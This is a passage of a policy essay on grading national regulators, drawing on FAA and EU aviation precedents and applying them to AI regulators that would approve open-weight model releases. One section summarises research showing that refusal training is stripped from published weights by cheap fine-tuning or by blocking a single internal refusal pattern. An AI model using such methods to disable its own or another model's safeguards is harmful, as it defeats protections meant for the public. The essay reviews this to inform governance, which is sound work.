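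The downgrade therefore took nothing from Russian airlines that they had not already lost. It may have warned travellers and other governments, but it gave Russia no reason to change course, because a freeze works on a government that expects its airlines to want new routes, and Russia no longer did. The same limit applied more widely. According to Fodor's, no airline from any Category 2 country was flying to the United States or sharing codes with a US airline in September 2023.

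### What downgrades do to traffic, staffing and accidents

Researchers studying downgrades have looked at money and passengers more than safety. Manuela and de Vera used monthly Philippine data from January 2000 to December 2012 to jointly estimate tourist spending, arrivals and length of stay. They included indicators for the periods after the FAA's downgrade and the EU's ban, and controlled for exchange rates, economic growth in rich countries and international shocks.

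| Estimated effect | FAA downgrade, 2008 | EU ban, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending, first 12 months | Down $28.28 million a month | Down $13.68 million a month |
| Share of that year's tourist spending | Almost 14% | Almost 7% |
| Tourist spending, to the end of 2012 | Down $37.46 million a month | Up |
| Tourist arrivals, short and long term | No decline | No decline |

Visitors kept coming but spent less, which the researchers attribute to shorter trips and the loss of high-spending tourists. No Philippine airline flew to Europe, but the ban could still plausibly have had this effect because most package tours included a domestic flight from Manila. eTurboNews reported cancellations by European tour groups soon after the ban.

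The downgrade, however, came in the year of the global financial crisis. The researchers cite work showing that tourists in a crisis tend to spend less on their holidays rather than give them up, and their controls may not have captured all of that drop in spending. They also had no comparison country, such as a similar destination that kept its grade. Their results are further in doubt because they estimate that the EU ban raised tourist spending in the long term, which is unlikely.

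Sarmidi and colleagues did use a comparison group. They took 445 observations of annual passenger numbers for 1994–2018 from six countries that the FAA had downgraded and 12 others. They estimated that a downgrade cut passenger numbers by 22.7 per cent, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. By the usual calculation, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 42 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent.

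The design has larger problems than the wide range. The published equation has no term for lasting differences between the two groups, and the comparison group includes the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Some of the 22.7 per cent may therefore be due to Ghana having fewer passengers than Germany. The comparison group also includes Nigeria, which had itself been in Category 2, according to the Inquirer column. The study treats the Philippine downgrade as ending in March 2011, but Manuela and de Vera date the upgrade to April 2014.

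Sarmidi and colleagues then applied their estimate to Malaysia, which the FAA downgraded in 2019. They predicted a loss of 722.5 million ringgit (0.06 per cent of GDP) and 2,540 jobs. Their prediction assumes that demand for Malaysian airlines would fall by 18 per cent, which looks much too high because a Category 2 rating directly limits only services to the United States.

A downgrade can be blamed for harm that came before it, as may have happened in Mexico. Aviación al Día's *Mexican airlines lost US$460 million* (2022) reports that Mexican airlines' share of international traffic fell from 31.8 per cent in 2019 to 24.6 per cent in early 2022, and quotes a study that blames both the pandemic and the downgrade. The 2021 share was 22.3 per cent. If that figure covers January to April, as the others appear to, the share reached its lowest point before the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021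 and was higher a year later. The downgrade may still have slowed the recovery, because it kept Mexican airlines from adding flights while US airlines could.

There are no comparable statistics on inspector staffing, only cases such as India and Mexico. India hired inspectors and kept its grade at the next audit, but Mexico had staffing problems again three years after its upgrade. These cases suggest that a downgrade can force a government to hire, and that the effect doesn't always last.

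The evidence on accidents is weaker still. A report adopted by the European Commission called the EU list "an efficient dissuasive measure", according to AeroSafety World (2010), but the Commission runs the list, and fatal accidents are too rare to show clearly whether it deters anyone. A major crash can also be a misleading sign of poor national oversight. Lion Air's crash came two years after the FAA restored Indonesia's Category 1 rating, but the aircraft had a flawed design that the FAA had approved.

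A better study would use a more frequent outcome, such as the faults foreign inspectors find on a country's aircraft. It would compare countries that narrowly failed an FAA assessment with those that narrowly passed. The FAA would have to release its findings for both groups, which it does not routinely do.

### Do the grades follow politics?

Goglia wrote that during his time at the accident board, from 1995 to 2004, it was common knowledge that some countries were too diplomatically sensitive to get the FAA rating they deserved. He said the FAA gave some of them extra help to avoid Category 2. His example in 2012 was India, which kept Category 1 while several of its airlines, including the state-owned Air India, were months behind in paying their pilots. He asked whether India's strategic importance was the reason, but offered no documents.

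The FAA downgraded India 16 months later. It had recorded its 31 findings in September 2013, and the Indian press had reported a likely downgrade in November. Both came before US authorities arrested an Indian diplomat in New York that December, which caused a serious dispute. The downgrade could also be read as political, since it came seven weeks after the arrest, but the order of events counts against that.

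Other countries friendly with the US have also received poor grades, which is further evidence against simple favouritism. Israel and Greece have both been in Category 2, according to the Inquirer column. The FAA has also downgraded the Philippines and Thailand, both US treaty allies, and has downgraded Mexico twice.

Russia is the best case for the charge that politics drives FAA downgrades. The FAA downgraded Russia eight weeks after the invasion of Ukraine and published no details, and no Russian airline was flying to the United States at the time. The lack of flights proves little, because no Thai airline was flying there either when the FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015, according to Business Traveller's *FAA downgrades Thailand's safety rating* (2015). There was also a real safety problem. ICAO, which has no stake in American foreign policy, reached a similar conclusion in June by its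 own procedure. The EU's aviation experts had unanimously backed adding 21 Russian airlines to its list in April, according to Aviation24.be, though EU governments were hardly neutral.

Politics mattered in the Russian case mainly because it created the problem. Without the war and the sanctions, the aircraft would have stayed on the Irish and Bermudan registers, and it would have been clear who was overseeing them.

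None of these cases disproves Goglia's claim, because he was complaining about downgrades that never happened. A list of allies in Category 2 shows that the FAA is willing to downgrade an ally, but not how many others it quietly warned, helped and then passed. India avoided a downgrade in 2009 by promising to hire staff. That is the kind of case Goglia had in mind, though the FAA's usual preference for letting regulators correct their faults would explain it equally well.

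Extra help may improve a sensitive country's regulator as much as a downgrade would have. But it harms everyone else who reads the grade. Another country would see the same Category 1 for a regulator that passed easily and for one that the FAA had to coach through, so it would have no reason to check the second more carefully.

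## Finding where AI rules already let one body rely on another

As of late 2026, no government or international body appears to have formally graded another country's AI regulator. A grade would not yet have much to measure, because hardly any public body has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it, whereas aviation regulators certify airlines and medicines regulators approve drugs. No country seems to accept another's approval of a model in place of its own.

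AI law does let some bodies rely on others in smaller ways, and in a few cases it also provides for ending that reliance.

| Arrangement | Subject of the judgement | How it can lose its standing | Role in a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Firms that certify high-risk AI systems | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal | None for general-purpose models |
| California, SB 53 | The text of a federal reporting rule | Compulsory revocation | None, because it covers only incident reports |
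| California, AB 1405 | AI auditors, from 2029 | Removal from a register | None |
| California, SB 813 | Organisations that verify AI systems, from 2027 | Suspension or termination | Only if the developer volunteers |
| US and UK joint tests | A single model | No standing to lose | Advice before release |

### How the EU removes a certifier

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers can assess many of these systems themselves, but some need a certificate from a "notified body", which is usually a private firm. A public authority in each member state designates and monitors these firms. All member states accept the certificates, so a careless certifier in one country is a problem for the whole EU.

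The procedure for removing a certifier is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*, a copy of the legal text:

1. Investigation. If the national authority has good reason to doubt a certifier, it must investigate without delay, explain its objections and let the firm respond.
2. Decision. If the doubts prove right, the authority restricts, suspends or withdraws the firm's designation, depending on how serious the failure is. It immediately informs the European Commission and the other member states.
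3. Warning. The certifier has 10 days to tell the makers whose systems it handles.
4. Review of earlier work. The authority assesses how the change affects certificates the firm has already issued, and reports within three months. It must make the firm suspend or withdraw any certificate that it should not have issued.

Other certificates can survive, on conditions that depend on what happened to the certifier.

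| Change to the certifier | When its sound certificates stay valid |
|---|---|
| Suspended or restricted | The authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for corrections |
| Suspended or restricted (alternative) | The authority confirms that the firm will issue no relevant certificates meanwhile, and another certifier takes over if the firm cannot monitor the old ones |
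| Withdrawn | For nine months, if the maker's national authority finds no risk and another certifier takes over at once; extensions can add up to 12 months |

The EU requirement to review a certifier's earlier approvals is the part most worth copying. That review has a fixed deadline, whereas the FAA has no general duty to recheck what a regulator approved before it was downgraded. But the EU sets no deadline for the investigation that comes first, so a certifier under investigation could keep issuing certificates for months. The review also helps only if the maker can still change or withdraw the product.

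National authorities may be reluctant to remove a certifier based in their own country. Under the European Commission's *Article 37*, the Commission must investigate when there is reason to doubt a certifier. If the certifier falls short, the Commission asks the member state to act. If the state does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

However, these two articles don't let anyone downgrade the national authority. If an authority overlooked five bad certifiers in a row, the Commission would have to deal with them one at a time, while other member states continued to accept certificates from a sixth certifier under the same authority. Aviation graders respond to such a pattern by judging the authority itself.

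The procedure also has little or no track record. In its 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the Commission reported delays in designating the national authorities and the certifiers. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### Certifiers from outside the EU

The Act has one rule on foreign certifiers. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a certifier from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a notified body if it meets the EU's requirements for certifiers or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. *Article 39*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links the rule to a recital in the Act. According to the recital, World Trade Organization commitments favour mutual recognition of certifiers' assessments wherever the certifiers are based.

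Under this rule, the EU would recognise a foreign firm, but in practice it would also rely on the foreign authority that supervises the firm. Each agreement would have to specify how that authority must work and who would withdraw the firm's permission, because Article 39 does not. The EU does not appear to have concluded such an agreement for AI yet, so negotiators could still include a right to suspend recognition, like the one in the US-EU agreement on factory inspections.

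Neither rule covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. The Act defines conformity assessment, the work that certifiers do, as checking whether high-risk systems meet its requirements. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, and the Commission supervises their developers directly. No one issues certificates for these models, so the EU has no foreign certificates to recognise. If a company builds a high-risk hiring tool on an open-weight model, a certifier might examine the tool, but only after the model's developer has published the weights.

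### California's clause on federal rules

California has the clearest duty to stop relying on another government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025). The law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them (section reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

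The same section lets the office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's reporting rules. The sequence is as follows:

1. The office may designate a federal rule if its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and if its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Developers need not send the federal reports to California.
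2. A developer that wants to use the federal rule tells the office so.
3. The developer then complies with California's section to the extent that it complies with the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law.
4. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

The office can therefore choose whether to start relying on a federal rule, but not whether to stop. This is stricter than the FAA's system, because the FAA can decide to give a weakening regulator more time. The third step is also sensible, because California can still punish a developer even if the federal government does not.

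Like Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the clause covers requirements but not their enforcement. Suppose a federal agency adopts a strict reporting rule and then loses the staff who read the reports. California would have no clear duty to revoke its acceptance unless the rule itself were weakened.

The section also doesn't require the office to recheck a federal rule at set intervals. This matters most for guidance documents, which an agency can usually rewrite more easily than a regulation. If an agency weakens a document the office has accepted, a developer can keep following the weaker version until the office revokes its acceptance. A yearly review would fix most of this with little work, because the office would only have to compare two texts.

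The clause covers only incident reports. California does not approve models under SB 53, so it has no approval to hand over to the federal government.

An outsider trying to grade the Californian office would also find little public evidence. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report, but it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. A foreign regulator would need a confidential agreement to learn whether the office had examined a serious incident properly.

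### Registers of private auditors

California passed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both about the people who check AI systems. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must create a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

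Auditors must register and supply information, but the official summary mentions no test of their competence. A foreign regulator would therefore learn from a registration number that California knows who the auditor is, but little about how well the auditor works.

The independence rules became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward could still have a reason to be lenient, much like India's airline inspectors on loan from the airlines.

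The same law contains a small example of one regulator relying on another. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the registration and independence rules because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the board, which has to investigate and report back. This lets the agency see how the board handles each case, but the summary mentions no way to end the exemption if the board handles them badly.

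The other law, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI systems and models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks its progress. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes the law as setting up a voluntary scheme, starting on 1 January, in which the state sets requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence. This is closer to WHO's evaluation of medicines regulators than the auditor register is, because an organisation would have to show that it can do the work.

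In a letter, BSA, a trade group for software companies, described a late draft of the bill under which the state would decide which organisations qualified and set procedures for suspending or terminating them. Amendments on 24 August removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and the plan for minimum safety standards, and made clear that developers don't have to hire a verifier before releasing a system. BSA welcomed these changes but still thought the scheme premature.

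Without a minimum standard, two verifiers could approve models using quite different tests. A country that wanted to accept Californian verifications would have to read each report to learn what the verifier had checked.

Illinois also has an AI audit law. As with California's, another government could rely on audits done under it, but that would mean trusting a private auditor and the state's supervision of that auditor. To grade Illinois as a regulator, that government would need evidence of how the state deals with bad audits.

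### Joint tests by national institutes

Government AI institutes come closer to the peer inspections of PIC/S. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model that the American and British institutes ran in 2024, before the company released it. They tested skills that could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or automating software work.

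A joint test lets each institute watch the other's methods. An American evaluator can see whether British colleagues overlook an obvious way to get dangerous answers out of a model, just as the FDA learned about European inspectorates by observing their audits. If the institutes often tested models together, they would collect much of the evidence needed to grade each other.

But the institutes were testing the model, and neither published a judgement on the other. They also had no power to stop the release, so neither country was accepting the other's decision. The arrangement depends on companies agreeing to share their models and on the two governments staying on good terms, and a public grade would strain both.

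### Certifying countries instead of firms

The fullest proposal for grading AI regulators predates all of these laws. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as the FAA grades foreign aviation authorities. The twelve researchers came mostly from universities and policy institutes, with two from Microsoft. They left out military AI because they expected agreement on it to take longer.

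The scheme would work in this order:

1. Governments and the new organisation agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. Each country writes them into its own law and creates a regulator. One version has licences for advanced models, for the firms that train them and for large data centres.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
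4. Certified countries refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export AI chips and models to them.

The researchers suggest requiring a licence for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, an example threshold that regulators would adjust over time. The national regulator would control access to the finished model, including measures against copying the weights. It could therefore refuse an open-weight release, and the international organisation would judge how well the regulator used that power.

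A country that lacks its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its firms. This would help small countries join, but the organisation would then certify those countries partly based on its own monitoring. The FAA faces a milder version of this problem when it helps a regulator and then reassesses it.

The proposal draws on three existing bodies:

- ICAO audits countries, and national regulators such as the FAA turn its standards into conditions for market access.
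- The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, audits countries' compliance with its standards. Ports can refuse or detain ships from a country that falls short.
- The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering. It checks whether countries achieve 11 defined results, beyond having the right laws, and puts weak ones on a "grey" or "black" list.

The third body is probably the best model for AI. A law against unsafe releases is easy to pass, but a results test checks whether the regulator has ever stopped one. Choosing which results to measure would be hard, though, because a regulator that has refused no releases may be lax or may have received only safe applications.

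Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can prohibit a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. In practice, Category 2 leaves existing flights in place, so the trade restrictions they propose look more like an EU ban. Their evidence that such regimes work is thin. They note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO's founding treaty was signed, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose enormously, but aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years regardless of audits. They also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the money-laundering rules in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure.

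### What happens when a country loses its certificate

A country that lost its certificate would lose access to AI markets in certified countries. Trager and colleagues rely on this threat to keep countries in the scheme. They would strengthen it by requiring every certified country to write the trade restrictions into its own law in advance. The restrictions would then apply by default, so governments would not have to find the political will to punish a failing country.

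The proposal does not appear to set out a procedure for taking a certificate away. It leaves open who can start a reassessment, how long the regulator has to respond, and what restrictions apply meanwhile, all of which the FAA and the EU have had to settle. It also has only two grades, and according to its conclusion, a country must "achieve and maintain full compliance" to be certified. Nearly every country would fail if ICAO's audits required full compliance.

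Automatic trade restrictions could make the certifier more reluctant to act, just as the severity of a country-wide airline ban may make the EU reluctant to impose one. Withdrawing a certificate from the United States or China would disrupt AI companies everywhere, and both countries would probably have influence in the organisation, since one option reserves board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI. The researchers recognise part of this danger, warning that if a major market left the scheme, others might follow until it weakened or collapsed.

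The certifier would also struggle to examine the most important regulators. To stop technical secrets from spreading, the researchers want national regulators to keep direct oversight of their own firms. The organisation would certify the American regulator, for example, without inspecting American laboratories. But in medicines, the best evidence about a regulator came from reading its finished assessments and watching its inspectors at work. For AI, those assessments may contain the information a government wants to keep secret.

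Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares intelligence from governments only with a few staff who sign confidentiality agreements. They expect this to ease the problem but not solve it. A country could also assess foreign regulators itself, as the FAA does.

Open-weight models create a different problem. The proposed import standard would require any AI used in making a product to come from a certified country. Suppose a certified country approves an open-weight model and loses its certificate a year later. By then firms in every certified country may be using the model, and the researchers do not settle whether their products would become illegal. Customs officers would also have trouble telling which model helped write a piece of software. The researchers concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and point to methods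 for marking digital files, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin has no reason to keep the mark.

### Proposals since 2023

No government has created the organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed, although they thought governments could agree on its structure within six months of a summit. Later proposals have often focused more on checking models and the computing power behind them.

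*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty that would apply above a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine each model and the developer's security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause. This design depends less on the quality of any one national regulator, because outsiders see the model before it is finished. But countries with leading AI companies would have to let foreign officials overrule them, which the 2023 proposal tried to avoid.

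*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al.) examines ten methods for detecting secret training runs and data centres, including whistleblowers and on-site inspections. These methods could show that a country had allowed training without a licence. They would be much less useful for detecting a regulator that licenses everything openly but tests it badly, which is the failure a downgrade is supposed to catch.

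### Who publishes open weights

Many large developers publish the weights of some of their models, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France, and Meta, Google and OpenAI in the United States. Some of these developers keep their most capable models closed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If a closed model gained a dangerous skill in January, an open-weight model of similar general ability would probably appear by about May. The estimate concerns overall capability, so the gap may be longer or shorter for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. Even with a generous allowance for this, the gap is short compared with a single FAA reassessment, which can take more than a year.

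### What happens after publication

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and then removed it, saying they had skipped a required test for toxic content. Users had already downloaded the model and put copies back online. The recall failed even though the mistake was minor and the company acted quickly and had good reason to want the model back. This is good evidence that a recall would also fail against people who wanted a more dangerous model.

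Even limited sharing can end the same way. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them where anyone could download them.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this with further training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did so in 2023 with Meta's Llama 2 models, using a single processor and less than $200. The largest model then refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two standard tests, and it kept its general abilities. A year later Arditi and colleagues found a method that needs no retraining. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, they identified a single pattern in the internal calculations that controlled refusal, and blocking it made the model comply with harmful requests.

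These experiments show that refusal training does not survive publication, but other protections might. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues reported that they had filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model resisted extensive retraining on such text because it had never learned the material an attacker wanted to recover, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. A developer has to choose this protection before training the model, so a regulator that first sees the model just before release would be too late to ask for it.

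### Who has to approve a release

Where the laws above apply, a developer generally doesn't need a public body's permission to publish weights. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their work, among other duties, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand information and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not reach copies of open weights that users already hold.

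California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers decide for themselves whether a model is ready to release. SB 813 adds a verifier only for developers that want one. The United States has no general federal licence for releasing a model.

China comes closer to requiring prior approval. Companies must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering certain generative AI services to the Chinese public. This duty applies to the service, and it is less clear whether it covers a company that only publishes weights for others to download. A foreign government that wanted to rely on Chinese approval would first have to find out whether officials had examined the model itself, including how it behaves with its safeguards removed, or only the chatbot built on it.

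## Setting rules that act before model weights are published

The FAA can enforce a Category 2 rating because a foreign airline has to land at an American airport. Published model weights don't pass through border checks, so if Canada refuses to accept a French approval of an open-weight release, Canadians can still download the model on the day it comes out. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain points.

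*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) treats mutual recognition as market access, so that a system certified in one region may operate in another. This suits a hosted service, because a country can block it. Refusing entry changes little once open weights are published, so a grade has to determine beforehand whether the regulator's permission to publish counts.

The scheme therefore needs a rule in each member country's law. Under this rule, a developer may publish the weights of a model above a set capability level only after a regulator with a valid grade has approved the release. If the regulator loses its grade, its approvals no longer satisfy the rule, even in its own country, and the developer has to wait or apply to another graded regulator.

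Applying the rule at home would be a lot for governments to accept, since a Category 2 rating has never stopped a Mexican airline from flying inside Mexico. If a government refuses, other members could still fine a developer that does business in their countries for publishing model weights under an approval they reject. The threat of a fine would matter to a company like Meta but hardly at all to a small laboratory with no foreign customers.

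*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft Chinese rules that would restrict exports of core technologies behind the country's most advanced models. The thresholds include 10^26 computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Depending on the final rules, a developer might need a licence before publishing weights that foreigners can download, which is roughly when a safety check would need to happen. But the licence would show other countries only that officials had allowed the export, not whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

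### Signals that an AI regulator is weakening

ICAO's eight critical elements carry over to AI fairly well. The table restates each one for a regulator that approves open-weight releases and gives a sign of decline that a grader could look for.

| Element | What an AI regulator needs | Early sign of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Primary legislation | Power to refuse a release and demand access to the model | A new law or court ruling narrows that power |
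| Specific regulations | Written danger thresholds that keep up with new models | Thresholds stay the same for a year while models improve |
| State system and functions | Its own budget, and independence from ministers and developers | No permanent head; a minister's office starts reviewing findings |
| Technical personnel | Evaluators who can strip out a model's safeguards and test what remains | Senior evaluators leave, especially for firms they oversee |
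| Guidance and tools | Private tests, written methods and enough computing power | Test questions leak into training data |
| Approval | Full access to each model before the decision | Developers refuse access, or allow only a few days |
| Surveillance | Tests of modified copies after publication | Nobody checks whether earlier approvals were right |
| Resolution of safety issues | Refusals and penalties that officials uphold | Managers override evaluators; one developer repeats the same fault |

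Surveillance has a smaller role here than in aviation. A regulator that finds a dangerous modified copy cannot recall the model, but it learns that its tests missed something, which matters for the next approval.

Staff losses and refused access are probably the most useful signs, because evidence of them exists outside the regulator. Evaluators announce new jobs, and developers keep records of how long they gave testers access. Overridden decisions are even more revealing but much easier to hide. To make them visible, the scheme could require evaluators to file a written recommendation before the decision and send the grader a copy.

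The US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, has recently shown such signs. It approves nothing and so is not a regulator, but other countries might want to rely on its work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has lost staff and has no permanent leader. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

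Three or four rows of the table would therefore have shown a problem by the autumn. But some people quoted in the same story think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. It needs more, since its $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre is also still working, and in October Scale AI published a 600-question chemistry test developed with it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This evidence would justify a reassessment but not yet a downgrade.

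Foreign graders would have trouble getting further using documents alone. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American framework for testing models before release is voluntary and covers hacking abilities. The text was still not public a month after the White House finalised it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

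Existing comparisons that rely on public information have the same limits. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts arrangements for governing AI agents into tiers from S down to D. It also has indicators for the mutual recognition of certification, such as whether the national accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement. Its recognition data come from public searches, which can find a signature but would miss most of the items in the right-hand column above.

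### Grading by what the model can do

A regulator may be able to test a small model properly but not one near the frontier. A single grade hides this difference, as Category 1 does in aviation, so the scheme could follow WHO's example and limit each grade to certain products. The lowest grade might let a regulator approve only models that add little to what anyone can already download. Anything more capable would require the top grade.

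The lowest band would use marginal risk, the term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses for the extra risk a release creates beyond that of existing models and other technologies. Above that band, the drafter could borrow from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards or maliciously retrains it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers, based on demonstrated safety and the context of the release.

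Banded grades make downgrades easier to impose, because the grader can take away a regulator's authority over the most capable models and leave the rest. But someone has to decide which band each model belongs to. Developers will prefer a lower band, and a weak regulator may agree with them. Bands could be based on the computing power used in training, which is easier to verify than a model's abilities, but a model trained with less computing power can still be dangerous.

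Small marginal risks can also add up, because each model may be only slightly riskier than the last. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The release therefore added little to what open-weight models could already do on that test, even though the best models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. The three-zone framework recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. A grading scheme should give that review to the grader, since a developer about to publish has an interest in the result.

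### No valid assessment, no recognition

A grade should have an end date, as a WHO listing does for its first five years, and a regulator's approvals should stop counting when that date passes. The FAA's 2022 policy in the Federal Register treated an assessment as unreliable after two years without regular safety contact. One year seems a sensible maximum for an AI grade, because the tests go out of date quickly.

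The rule could punish sound regulators for the grader's delays. One short, published extension would be fair if the regulator had offered dates and the grader could not come, but not if the regulator caused the delay.

The early years would be harder. *Aviation Safety* (1992), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that only 6 of 15 countries the FAA had visited met international standards. If AI regulators do no better, most countries will start without a valid grade, and their developers will need approval from abroad.

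Governments would then press the grader to accept every regulator by a fixed date. The United States and the EU did something similar with aircraft repair. Under a 2011 agreement, European inspectors took over checks on more than 400 repair stations that the FAA had certified in Europe. *FAA Has Not Effectively Implemented Repair Station Oversight in the European Union*, an American inspector general's audit, found that the FAA met the transfer deadline without first making sure that the European authorities were ready. An AI scheme should instead recognise regulators one at a time, as the US Food and Drug Administration did with Europe's factory inspectorates.

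### A freeze with an end date

Under a freeze on notice, a regulator's new approvals stop counting when the grader announces a reassessment. The FAA adopted this rule for airlines in 2022 and suspended it in 2024. The freeze should end automatically after six months unless the grader has published a finding. Otherwise, the grader could keep a country suspended indefinitely without proving anything. But a weak regulator might withhold evidence until the six months ran out, so time the grader spends waiting for documents or access should not count toward the limit.

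The grader should also publish in advance which events start a freeze. One documented override of the evaluators might be enough, while a resignation should count only together with another sign. If the trigger is vague, the grader will probably hesitate. GAO described a case in which the FAA took two and a half months to increase its checks on a foreign airline, which by then had been in four serious incidents in US airspace.

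Developers need an alternative during the freeze, like the leasing exception in Category 2, so the scheme should let them apply to another graded regulator. Some developers would look for the most lenient regulator, so the application should include every earlier refusal and the test results that led to it.

### Approvals that developers have not used yet

When a freeze begins, some applications will still be under review, and some developers will have approval but won't have published their weights yet. The scheme should suspend both the reviews and the unused approvals. Category 2 lets existing flights continue, but a similar exception would allow releases based on approvals that the grader has begun to doubt.

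GAO (2005) describes a modest precedent. When the FAA had safety concerns about a proposed code-share, it sometimes put its review on hold to give the airlines time to resolve them. On four occasions between February 2000 and September 2004, US airlines suspended existing code-shares themselves because the FAA was questioning the foreign regulator. The Department of Transportation authorised or reauthorised code-shares 270 times in that period and suspended none over known safety concerns. These figures suggest that delaying an approval is much easier than withdrawing one.

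The developer in the second group has a fair complaint, since it did everything the law asked and may already have announced a launch date. But a rule that lets it go ahead would cause a worse problem, because any rumour of a freeze would make developers with unused approvals publish at once, and the least careful would have the most reason to hurry.

### A hold period before the approval counts

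A hold period removes most of that incentive. The developer must wait, say, three months after the regulator's approval before publishing, so a freeze that begins during the wait still applies to the model.

The developer does not have to keep the model secret during the hold. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing research papers first, then access through a hosted service, and only later the weights. The yellow zone in the three-zone framework allows similar steps. Customers could use the hosted version during the three months, and outside researchers could look for dangers the regulator had missed. If they found one, the developer could still switch the service off.

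The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so a three-month hold could leave a model looking dated on the day it came out. Predictable timing would reduce this problem. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* criticizes American open releases as one-off events that other developers cannot plan around. It proposes that companies publish on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. A company could then include the three-month hold in its schedule.

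### A second check for the most capable models

For the highest band, a member country could use reliance instead of recognition, accepting the first regulator's test results as evidence but having a second regulator make its own decision. This takes more work, but it is the only one of these rules that can catch a bad approval while the first regulator's grade is still good.

Aviation added a second check after a Swissair flight crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing 229 people. Delta, a US airline, had also sold seats on the flight. The United States had relied on the foreign partner's home regulator for safety, but from 2000 US airlines had to audit their code-share partners every two years. GAO estimated that 68 per cent of the findings in those audits lacked complete documentation that the problem had been corrected, which shows how easily a second check can become a formality.

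The second team should therefore run its own tests before it reads the first team's report. If both teams use the same public tests, they will tend to miss the same things, especially when the model was trained on the questions. Foreign authorities that accepted the FAA's work on the Boeing 737 MAX missed the same flaw the FAA did.

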